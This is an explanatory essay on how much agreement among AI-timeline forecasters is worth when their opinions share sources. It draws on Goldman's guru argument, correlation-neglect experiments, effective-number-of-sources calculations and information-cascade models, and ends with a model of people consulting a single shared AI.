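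The scientists in Huang's model also judged one another by results, but they ended up worse off. Huang suggests that some earlier models in the same family as Douven and Kriegeskorte's turn out well partly because their agents learn slowly, trying many sources before settling on any. That is a reason to be wary of shared reputations, since one spectacular correct prediction can make a forecaster famous overnight.

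These models also need a steady supply of outcomes that everyone can check, which doesn't yet exist for most of what matters about AGI. The bookkeeper can still learn the same way on a small scale. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that some AI milestone will be reached by the end of 2027, another gives 15%, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the better judge. If the milestone is reached, she should become 80% confident in the first forecaster. If it isn't, her confidence in him should fall to 32%. She still shouldn't dismiss him, because his forecast gave a 40% chance of that outcome.

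## How much agreement is worth when sources share an origin

It takes a long time for results to show which forecasters are good, but in the meantime the bookkeeper can count how many people agree. In late November 2026 she might have counted Patel, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, two colleagues who listen to Patel, and a cousin who reads Mowshowitz, all of whom think superintelligence may be only a few years away. How much this should change her view depends on belief dependence, the degree to which people's agreement comes from a shared source rather than from separate evidence.

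### The guru and the followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing by polling the followers, however many there are. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a second, third and fourth person doesn't make it any more likely to be true if they all only passed on what they had heard.

Followers who believe exactly what their guru believes are exactly as reliable as he is. A rule that gives some weight to everyone who does better than guessing, such as the one in a model by the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, would therefore give each follower as much weight as the guru. Goldman uses probability theory to show why this is a mistake.

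Write H for a claim, such as superintelligence by 2030, and X and Y for the facts that a first and a second person believe it. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if H is true than if H is false. To update on the evidence, a person multiplies her odds on H by this ratio. For the two beliefs together it is

Suppose X and Y are reports from two sources that both support a claim H about AI timelines. Their combined weight as evidence is P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]. The first factor is the weight of X alone, and the second is what Y adds once X is known. If the second source simply repeats the first, Y is equally likely given X whether or not H is true, so the second factor is 1 and Y adds no evidence.

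The first bracket is what the first person's belief is worth alone, and the second is what the other person's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the follower adds nothing. Goldman points out that the second bracket also equals 1 for someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that chance is the same when the guru is right as when he is wrong. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

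Suppose the bookkeeper gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks one forecaster's word has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten friends then tell her that it is coming by 2030, all of them repeating him:

| What she takes the evidence to be | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster, repeated by friends who would have repeated him anyway | 3 | 43% |
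| Three separate sources as good as the forecaster | 27 | 87% |
| Ten separate sources as good as the forecaster | 59,049 | 99.99% |

The right answer is 43%. If she treats each friend as a fresh source, she is nearly certain long before the tenth has spoken.

Her friends' agreement would be additional evidence if they were more likely to repeat the forecaster when he is right. If a friend would repeat him 90% of the time when he is right but only 60% of the time when he is wrong, that friend's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise the bookkeeper's probability from 43% to 53%.

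Goldman describes two ways a second person can become choosier about agreeing with the first. They can reach the belief by a route that bypasses the first person, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment does, or they can hear the first person's reasons, look for objections the first person hadn't considered, and agree only after answering them. METR's staff did something close to the first of these. Anthropic had already said that AI was doing more and more of its research, but METR's staff looked for themselves and could have said that Anthropic was exaggerating. Their agreement was therefore worth much more than that of a journalist repeating a press release.

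Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

### Followers who think for themselves

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument. He holds that a dependent opinion can sometimes add support, that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, though he agrees that it is often a bad idea. He also thinks Goldman's principle points towards something important, which economists bring out better in their work on information cascades, where people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

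Multiplying the likelihood ratios is hard to fault, since a second ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The dispute is over how often the second ratio equals 1. Most of Patel's listeners would have rejected a prediction of superintelligence within a week, so a friend who repeats "by 2030" at least finds that date possible. But if listeners reject only absurd dates, they would accept 2030 whether it was right or wrong, and the friend's agreement would have a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

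Lackey goes further than Coady and doubts that anyone can say what kind of dependence would make an opinion worthless. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, sets out Lackey's argument with a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad copies. It seems that this should count as one opinion against one.

Lackey argues that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he checked it, or at least asked himself whether she was any good, his agreement is some evidence, because an answer two people have looked at is more likely to be right than one only a single person has looked at. If he copied it without caring whether Beth was competent or her answer plausible, his opinion is worthless, but Lackey says this is because he formed it irrationally and so is no longer the equal of the other two.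 Either way, she argues, we don't need a special rule that discounts dependent opinions.

Barnett replies that this works only if being someone's equal means being equally rational. If it means being equally accurate, the parrot is Beth's equal, and something other than his reliability has to explain why he adds nothing. Barnett also describes a case without copying. Millions of people judge a passing chicken to be male from its strut, using a rule of thumb that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may never have met, and each may have discovered the rule alone. One person, Dawn, judges the chicken female from its head movements, using a different rule that is also right 90% of the time. An onlooker should be undecided, even though millions disagree with Dawn, because their judgments together count as only one use of one method.

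### Agreement that one could have predicted

According to Barnett, the value of agreement depends on whether an onlooker should have expected it. If someone who knew Beth's answer could have been certain of Chad's, his answer adds nothing to hers. The two answers are fully independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning Beth's answer doesn't change the probability of Chad's.

Barnett's example uses students who each get five yes-or-no questions in six right. The value of their agreement depends on how they are related:

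| How Chad arrives at his answer | Confidence in an answer that he and Beth share |
|---|---|
| He always copies Beth | 83% |
| He copies Beth, but catches and corrects half her mistakes | 91% |
| He works separately, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers | 96% |
| He and Beth never make a mistake on the same question | 100% |

The last row is surprising because those two students are not independent. They disagree as often as two people that accurate can. Barnett suggests that something like this happens when people have complementary skills, or when each always looks for reasons to contradict the other. Erdil and Kokotajlo's relationship is somewhat like this. Both put the chance of an intelligence explosion that outdoes every human expert before 2029 at about 20% or higher. Their agreement on that minimum deserves more confidence than a figure on which two members of the AI Futures Project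 agree.

Predictability also depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose Chad copies Beth only after deciding that she is reliable. His matching answer is evidence that he thought well of her, but it adds nothing if listeners already knew that he trusts her. The bookkeeper's colleagues had been recommending Patel to her for two years, so when they changed their estimates to 2030 along with him, she had no reason to change hers any further than his essay had already led her to.

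But agreement can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and he is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only how the die fell. Goldman's ratio gives the same result, because Chad is as likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong as when she is right.

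Patel's change of mind looks valuable on this account because it was much harder to predict than Larsen's view. Anyone who knew that Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027* could have guessed Larsen's view in November, but Patel had been telling people for more than a year that AI lacked a crucial ability. However, Larsen helped him with the essay, and its first piece of evidence was the METR report that the AI Futures Project had also relied on.

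When an argument has persuaded people, Barnett proposes asking how likely they were to accept a good argument from that speaker and how likely they were to accept a bad one. If the speaker is very charismatic, or explains things as well as Patel does, the two probabilities may be nearly equal. In that case, the fact that Patel's listeners agree with his new essay is weak evidence for it, even if they considered the argument and were sincerely persuaded.

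### Two forecasters who both say 70%

Professional forecasters often look at much the same evidence, though they seldom copy one another outright. Suppose the bookkeeper starts at 50% on whether AI will reach some milestone next year. Two forecasters she trusts, who also started at 50%, each tell her 70%, so each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3.

Suppose a woman and two people she trusts all start at 50% on a claim about AI timelines, and the two people each move to 70% after seeing some evidence. Each one's evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If their evidence is entirely separate, she should multiply the ratios, which gives 49/9 and a probability of about 84%. If they both reached 70% by reading the same report, she should be at 70%, because there is only one report. In an intermediate case, they share one finding and each has one of their own, all equally strong. Each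 finding then has a ratio of about 1.53, and the three together should bring her to 78%.

A simple average of the two forecasts is 70% in every case. An average or a median is therefore a good way to pool forecasts from people who have the same evidence, but the result is not confident enough when their evidence differs. If a survey covered AI researchers at a thousand institutions and each knew something the others didn't, their combined view should be more confident than the typical respondent's.

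The 70% answer assumes that she trusts both forecasters to read the report correctly. If they sometimes misread evidence, a second reading of the same report helps, just as it helps to have a second doctor look at the same scan. So the many forecasters who discussed METR's report in November told her little about how fast Anthropic was moving that she hadn't already learned from the report. They did tell her something about how to interpret it, but Lifland and colleagues, Mowshowitz and Tadepalli disagreed on the interpretation.

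### The effective number of sources

For larger groups, statisticians have a convenient summary. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach some milestone, and are equally accurate. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, so that r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Averaging n estimates with unrelated errors divides the expected squared error by n. When the errors are correlated, averaging multiplies it by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. The group is therefore worth as much as

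n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are unrelated. This is the effective number of sources:

| People in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 91 | 91 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The last row has as many people as AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. The effective number of people never exceeds 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, a crowd of any size is worth at most two independent people.

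One independent source can add more information than a thousand more people who share an origin with those already consulted. Suppose the bookkeeper has heard from 91 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and then finds an equally accurate person whose errors are independent of theirs. The effective number of independent sources rises from about two to about three, and she should give the new person about a third of the total weight. If she averages all 92 estimates, the new person gets only about 1% of the weight, and she loses almost all the benefit of the new estimate.

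Finding r is difficult because it concerns errors, and people can agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two of Barnett's students working separately would give the same answer 72% of the time just because both are good. To measure r, someone has to compare many forecasts with what happened, and few AI forecasts have come due. For all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred. This is a bad sign, because adding more forecasters doesn't reduce an error that nearly all of them make.

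Someone can also know why people's views are correlated without knowing how strongly. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) considers someone who knows that her sources are related only because they all draw on one common origin, which she can't see. Knowing this doesn't rule out any pattern of correlation. So even if the bookkeeper learned that everyone she listens to had started from the same discussion group, she would still have to judge how much each had added.

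### Whom forum users deferred to

Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised the suspicion that most timelines go back to about ten people, and ended by inviting readers to fill in a survey he was running to check it. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site where people discuss AI and reasoning, named the people or sources they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) gives the results.

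Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, whose influential Bio Anchors forecast compared the computing power needed to train a human-level AI with estimates based on the brain and evolution. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving first choices three points, second choices two and third choices one changed the order a little but left the same people at the top.

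The organisers then grouped names whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors in one cluster around Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a major funder of AI safety work. They put Yudkowsky in another with his research institute, MIRI, and left Kokotajlo on his own. This leaves three main clusters apart from the respondents' own thinking. If the bookkeeper had met a dozen forum users in 2022 and most had given her similar dates, she might have been hearing Cotra's forecast several times over.

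We can't tell from the survey how common this was in general. Anyone on the two forums could answer, and people with strong views about timelines or deference were probably more likely to. Respondents ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, so someone who deferred entirely to Cotra looks the same in the results as someone who gave her slightly more weight than the others. Respondents also had to decide for themselves when thinking about someone else's argument counts as having their own view.

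In a comment on the results, one reader wrote that they might have been too eager to claim an independent view. They had picked up some of their beliefs by spending time with a group of people, and even after trying to think the question through, they were still strongly affected by Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years. Another commenter suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones. Both effects would make the real concentration greater than the tally suggests.

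The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates both *AI 2027* and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. But who relies on whom is still an open question in 2026. Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They call these methods "independent" and think the consistent shift strengthens the signal.

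Researchers answering a survey, traders in a prediction market and people who model computing trends use separate methods, but they all watched the same AI systems come out. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the researchers' survey. Traders can also read the surveys and the models before they trade. To apply Goldman's test, suppose that AGI is many decades away. All three forecasts could still easily have moved earlier together after a run of impressive products, so their agreement is worth much less than three independent confirmations. It is probably worth more than one, because the computing models also rest on hardware and investment figures that could have fallen short of expectations.

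Sarma and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their study. This matters to anyone reading it for a view from outside the usual circle, though it doesn't mean either of them shaped its conclusions. Sarma and colleagues also argue that AGI forecasting draws on too narrow a set of methods and disciplines, and they want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join in. By the effective-number calculation, one good historian whose mistakes differ from everyone else's would add more than several more models of computing power.

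### Whether people correct for shared sources

People can only discount an overlap if they notice it and see what it implies. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) tested whether they do. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally good but noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, which had averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively.

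Both groups had the same information, because a participant in the second group could recover each hidden estimate by doubling an intermediary's report and subtracting A's figure. The instructions explained the arrangement with a diagram, and participants had to work out some of the intermediaries' reports themselves before they began.

In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The first group saw those four estimates. The second group saw computer A's 12 and the average of 12 with each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging the second group's numbers gives 9.88, because A's 12 counts for five-eighths of the result instead of a quarter. The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. The container held 10 items, so the mistake brought the second group closer to the right answer. In another task the container held 46,422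 items and computer A had drawn a very low 12,340. The first group's median was 38,889, close to the best possible estimate, while the second group's was 30,054. The second group's answers leaned towards computer A's estimate in all ten tasks, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in nine.

In the published version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann measured this on a scale where 0 is the correct use of the information and 1 is taking every report at face value. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate ones. Tripling the prize money barely changed the medians, which were then 0.65 and 0.02. When they sorted the people who saw overlapping reports into two types, about 17% handled the overlap almost perfectly and the other 83% were mostly fooled by it.

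Participants made the mistake even with the diagram in front of them, which a podcast listener never has. But the error disappeared easily. In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0.00. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants had the computational skills they needed, and that drawing their attention to the separate underlying estimates changed their answers a great deal. The bookkeeper could probably work out how much her ten friends' agreement is worth if someone told her that all ten had listened to the same episode, but in ordinary life nobody does.

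Two further experiments in the 2013 version are closer to how people encounter forecasts. In one, participants read two newspaper articles, each reporting a different research institute's forecast of German economic growth, and then made their own forecast. It was easy to see that the two forecasts were correlated, but participants still tended to count the shared part twice.

In the other experiment, 288 people traded an asset whose value was the hidden number. Where traders had overlapping information, prices rose too high when computer A's estimate was high and fell too low when it was low. The traders most prone to the error bought more during the bubbles and earned less. The error moved prices even though traders could lose money by making it and learned the true value after every round. A prediction market on AGI, where nobody will learn the true value for years, has no obvious protection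 against the same error.

Chatbots add another source whose overlap with the rest is hard to see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person who combines her own information with an AI system's and treats the two as separate when they partly overlap. The AI then has less to teach her than she thinks, and she counts the shared information twice. If there is no overlap, her assumption does no harm. When a bookkeeper listens to Patel and then asks a chatbot when to expect superintelligence, the two sources probably overlap a lot, because the chatbot may well have learned about the subject from transcripts of his podcast and from the forecasters he interviews. If it gives her a similar date, she should hardly change her belief.

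The kind of overlap also matters. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with a common background, such as two doctors with the same training. In the experiments they review, people without special training failed to see that shared evidence makes a second report partly redundant, but judged the effect of a shared background more accurately. They also tended to miss cases where dependent sources are worth more than independent ones.

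Even a perfect reasoner would struggle to judge how much agreement is worth among forecasters who talk to each other. The standard tool for such problems is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability attached to each link. Pilditch and colleagues find that it works well for a few sources but can't, in its current form, represent even a small social network, where the people someone hears from also hear from one another. This is because the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form loops, while forecasters often influence each other in both directions. For example, Kokotajlo debates Erdil on Patel's podcast, Mowshowitz comments on what Patel says, and Patel answers his critics in his next essay.

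## Information cascades and when they arise

Influence is easier to trace when it runs only one way, as when people decide in turn and each can see the earlier decisions. Economists have studied this arrangement since the early 1990s and found that a long line of people, each with some evidence of their own, can all settle on the same wrong answer even though they all reason soundly.

An information cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on her own evidence, because the earlier choices outweigh it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that one journal has rejected. Referees make mistakes, but the rejection is still evidence about the paper, so a referee at a second journal who hears of it should lean towards rejecting too. If the second journal also rejects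 the paper, a third referee who knows of both rejections may reject it even if he liked it.

Someone in a cascade wants the right answer but sees only what earlier people chose. She gives those choices exactly the weight they deserve, unlike Enke and Zimmermann's participants, who double counted information. People can also agree without being in a cascade. Some like to match their friends, or expect trouble if they don't, and would go along even with a view they thought false. Others have gained evidence by hearing reasons they found convincing.

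Pressure to conform gets harder to break as more people join in. An information cascade, however, can include thousands of people and still rest on very little evidence, so a small piece of news can end it.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

Suppose people take turns predicting, yes or no, whether AI will reach some milestone next year. Before seeing any evidence, they all think yes and no are equally likely. Each person then gets one piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and errors in different people's evidence are unrelated. Everyone hears the earlier answers, but nobody sees anyone else's evidence.

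Ann goes first. Her evidence points to yes, which makes her 70% confident that the answer is yes, so she answers yes. Everyone can work out from her answer what her evidence was.

Bob combines Ann's evidence with his own. If his also points to yes, his odds of yes are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of 84%, and he answers yes. If his points to no, the two pieces cancel and leave him at 50%. In the usual version of the model, he then goes with his own evidence, so his answer, like Ann's, reveals which way his evidence pointed.

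Carol has now heard two yeses, which put her at 84% before she considers her own evidence. If her evidence points to no, her odds fall to 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 70%, and yes is still the better answer. She answers yes whatever her evidence is, so Dan learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he answers yes too, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. A cascade therefore begins the first time such a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 9/(49 + 9), or about 15.5%.

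That is better than Ann's 30% chance of error on her own, but poor for a long queue. If a hundred people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 60,000 times. A queue of any length does only slightly better than five people who pool their evidence, who would be wrong 16.3% of the time. On average, only about 3.4 people's evidence affects the outcome. Everyone else has evidence too, but no reason to reveal it, since each person is trying to answer correctly, not to inform the next.

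The outcome therefore depends heavily on the order in which people speak. If the first four pieces of evidence point to yes, yes, no and no, everyone ends up saying yes, but in the reverse order the same evidence leads everyone to say no.

The 15.5% chance of a wrong cascade also depends on what Bob does when he is undecided. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' original paper, he tosses a coin. His yes is then weaker evidence, since it may reflect only the coin, but two yeses are still enough to make Carol ignore her own evidence. The chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 24.7%.

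A better-informed first speaker can make later speakers less accurate. Suppose Ann speaks first and her evidence is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Bob should follow her even when his evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him. They all then rely on Ann's evidence alone and are wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. A podcaster who interviews his most famous guest first uses the opposite order, so that guest can sway the later ones.

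A single public report can end the cascade that Carol joined, even if it is only as reliable as one person's evidence. Suppose the report points to no. The next person's starting figure drops from 84% to 70%. If her own evidence also points to no, she is at 50% and answers no, so people's answers begin to reveal their evidence again.

### Why exact probabilities help

Carol's answer was useless to Dan because she could say only yes or no. If she had reported her probability, he could have worked out her evidence. After two people whose evidence pointed to yes, she would have put the probability of yes at 93% if her evidence agreed and 70% if it didn't. Dan could have combined her figure with his own evidence, and the next person could have done the same with his. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, showed that when people's choices reveal their exact beliefs, rational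 people almost surely converge on the truth.

Reporting even rough probabilities helps a lot. If Ann, Bob and the others each rounded their probability to the nearest 10%, a cascade would start only when one side was ahead by five pieces of evidence. The cascade would be wrong about 1.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% for yes-or-no answers. But cascades can return when the highest probability people can report is too low. If nobody can report more than 75%, everyone whose probability is higher gives the same answer.

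Very strong evidence also prevents wrong cascades from lasting. After two yeses, someone whose own evidence is right 90% of the time and points to no would put the chance that yes is correct at about 38%, so she would answer no. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if arbitrarily strong evidence can turn up, however rarely, someone will eventually overturn every wrong cascade. A cascade can last only where there is a limit to how strong anyone's evidence can be.

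### People who forget that others copied

Lee's result holds only if Dan realises that Carol's figure already includes Ann's and Bob's evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010) asked what happens if people miss this and treat every figure they hear as if it reflected only the speaker's own evidence. The third speaker then counts the first speaker's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the count doubles with each new speaker.

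The table applies their rule to evidence that is right 70% of the time, when the first two pieces point to yes and the next three to no:

| Speaker | Evidence points to | Correct probability of yes | Probability if each speaker forgets that others copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | yes | 84% | 84% |
| Carol | no | 70% | 84% |
| Dan | no | 50% | 97% |
| Eve | no | 30% | 99.9% |

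Eve is almost certain the answer is yes, although her own evidence and most of the evidence overall point to no. This happened even though all five people in the queue reported their exact probabilities.

In a simulation with evidence of varying strength, Eyster and Rabin found that when speakers forget that those before them were also copying, about 11% of queues have become at least 95% sure of the wrong answer by the tenth speaker, compared with 0.2% when speakers are rational. They also describe three people who take turns speaking and keep receiving new evidence forever. Each would eventually find the truth alone, but if they make the same mistake about one another, all three can become certain of a falsehood.

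A rational person who starts at 50% can become 99% sure of a false claim at most about 1% of the time, however she gets her information. So if a whole community is nearly certain of something false, a rational cascade is an unlikely explanation. People in a cascade should know that it rests on little evidence. After a hundred yeses in a row, a rational newcomer would be 84% sure, because she would know that only the first two are evidence. Someone who treated every yes as new evidence would be nearly certain.

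### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the cascade model by having students guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student privately saw one ball and heard the earlier guesses. The ball's colour indicated the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them rational.

Later experimenters doubted that participants were reasoning as the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices better than correct updating did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and looked at situations where participants would have earned more on average by copying earlier participants, given how those participants had actually behaved, than by following their own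 evidence. In most of these, participants stuck with their own evidence and lost money. The average participant abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. Carol's odds after two yeses are 7 to 3, so the average participant in her place would only just have copied.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) replied in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that the bias was real but smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the evidence from the experiments' results, although the experimenters had set it themselves and told the participants what it was. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values to analyse 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Participants made the better choice 60% of the time when that meant copying others, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and 92% of the time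 when it meant following their own evidence. Their reluctance to copy lost them little money, since they still earned 87% of the possible amount when copying was the better choice. It also helped later participants, because people who followed their own evidence revealed it.

These experiments used yes-or-no choices. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015), participants reported exact numbers. Each of 168 students in London privately received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin tosses. They had to enter the sum of their own number and all the earlier participants' private numbers, and they could see every earlier entry.

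When the students entered their numbers one at a time, each only had to add their own number to the last entry, and about 75% of them did so. Most of the others overcounted. On average the students earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

In another version, four students entered numbers at once. All four second-round entries included the same four first-round numbers, so third-round participants had to add up the second-round entries and subtract three times the sum of the first-round ones. Only about 35% of them subtracted anything. The entries grew far too extreme, and participants would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone else.

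The second version is closer to how AI forecasters work. Several of them publish in the same week after reading the same earlier forecasts, so a reader has to know who read whom to avoid counting those earlier forecasts more than once. But most forecasters publish their reasons, which the students could not do.

### Do AI timelines spread this way?

The bookkeeper learns about other people's timelines partly from numbers and partly from what people do. Patel gives a date and the AI Futures Project publishes probabilities, but when a colleague signs up for retraining, she learns only that the colleague thought it worth the money. Career moves, headlines and signatures on open letters are similarly coarse. If people sign a letter whenever they think the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, readers can't tell a signer at 6% from one at 90%. They also can't see who read the letter and declined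 to sign.

The $5,500 retraining course described earlier, which is worth taking only if superintelligence by 2030 is more than 55% likely, shows how a yes-or-no choice can lead an office to the wrong decision. Suppose the bookkeeper's colleagues decide in turn whether to enrol. They all start at 50%, and each has evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first colleague declines, favourable evidence can bring the second back only to 50%, so he declines too, and so does everyone after him. A refusal by the first colleague is therefore enough to start a cascade against the course, while a cascade in its favour takes two enrolments. The office has a 38% chance of settling on not enrolling if superintelligence is coming by 2030, but only an 11% chance of settling on enrolling if it isn't. When acting on a short timeline costs money, cascades tend to favour doing nothing.

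In a real office, somebody would ask the first colleague why he declined. If he said he couldn't afford the course, the others would learn nothing about superintelligence from his refusal, and the second colleague could rely on his own evidence. If he said he had read something discouraging, the second colleague would still have reason to decline. But he could then explain his own evidence, and the third colleague would know both pieces of evidence, not just the two refusals. A cascade of career moves is more likely among people who watch one another from a distance, such as strangers on a professional networking site.

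Published forecasts fit the model less well. Lifland and colleagues set out their probabilities, methods and reasons, so a reader can examine the evidence directly. Still, a stated median is less informative than the exact probabilities in Lee's result, and listeners often don't know whether it is someone's independent impression or already includes other people's views. The error that Eyster and Rabin describe is therefore a bigger worry than a cascade among people who follow published forecasts closely.

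In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved to earlier dates within about two weeks. This need not mean that one cascade gave way to another, because METR's report was strong new evidence, and people who paid no attention to one another would also have moved after reading it. A better fit within the theory is the set of models Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in which people can choose when to act. Everyone waits until the best-informed person moves, and then the others follow at once. Mowshowitz describes something similar when he complains about people who waited for METR.

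Nobody has yet measured whether cascades occur in beliefs about AI timelines. To detect one, a researcher would need to know what each person believed before hearing anyone else, what they heard and in what order, and what they said afterwards. Clarke's 2022 survey recorded whom forum users deferred to, but not what they would have thought on their own.

### Popular threads and late checks

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, studied something easier to observe, which is how soon people in online discussions of AI agents ask for evidence or provide it. They collected 865 threads from two communities on Reddit, posted between 1 January and 6 February 2026. People in r/moltbook mostly speculate about what agents can do, while people in r/openclaw mostly discuss how to run them. Shi and DiFranzo counted a comment as a check if it contained a link or words such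 as "source", "proof" or "I checked". They then compared the top quarter of threads by score with the rest:

| | Top quarter by score | Other threads |
|---|---|---|
| r/moltbook, threads with a check | 33.0% | 16.1% |
| r/moltbook, median wait for the first check | 4.2 hours | 20 minutes |
| r/openclaw, threads with a check | 54.2% | 35.1% |
| r/openclaw, median wait for the first check | almost none | almost none |

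The waiting times cover only threads in which somebody checked. In r/openclaw, the slowest quarter of first checks took at least about four hours in popular threads, but only at least about five minutes in the others.

Shi and DiFranzo interpret the delay as readers treating popularity as proof and leaving the checking to others. This would resemble a cascade, since an upvote is a coarse choice that later readers can see. But popular threads attracted checks about twice as often in r/moltbook, and more often in r/openclaw too, so the summary's claim that checks in such threads were often "entirely absent" goes beyond the results. The delay may simply arise because popular threads keep collecting comments, including late checks, whereas a thread that stops getting comments within an hour can only have a check in that hour.

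The communities were also small. A thread needed a score of only 6 in r/moltbook and 3 in r/openclaw to reach the top quarter, and the average thread had about two comments. Shi and DiFranzo did not measure what readers believed, whether the claims were true or whether anyone upvoted because others had, and they did not single out claims about timelines. Their evidence is consistent with people spreading claims about AI before checking them, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored their own judgment.

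### When many people ask the same AI

Chatbots could change how cascades form, because many people can get their evidence from one source without anyone else knowing. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models people who choose in turn, some relying on their own evidence and the rest on one AI system that gives them all the same answer. Each person sees the earlier choices but not who used the AI.

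When many people consult the same AI, their answers tend to match, which makes long runs of agreement more common. But rational observers know that a run may come from one AI and give it less weight, so they keep using their own evidence for longer.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how reliable the AI is. Suppose people's own evidence is right 70% of the time. If the AI is less reliable than that, its users soon follow the crowd, so their choices don't reveal what it told them. When more than half the people in the queue use it, a wrong cascade is more likely than without the AI. When only a few do, the result depends on how undecided people choose, and the AI can help by delaying the cascade.

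If the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, the queue ends up wrong exactly as often as the AI is. After a long run of yeses, everyone who relies on their own evidence says yes, so the first no must come from an AI user and reveals the AI's answer. That answer is strong enough that everyone afterwards follows it. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the queue is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 15.5% for Ann's queue. But the error rate stays at 10% however many people have independent evidence, because nobody's own evidence changes their answer once the AI's answer is known.

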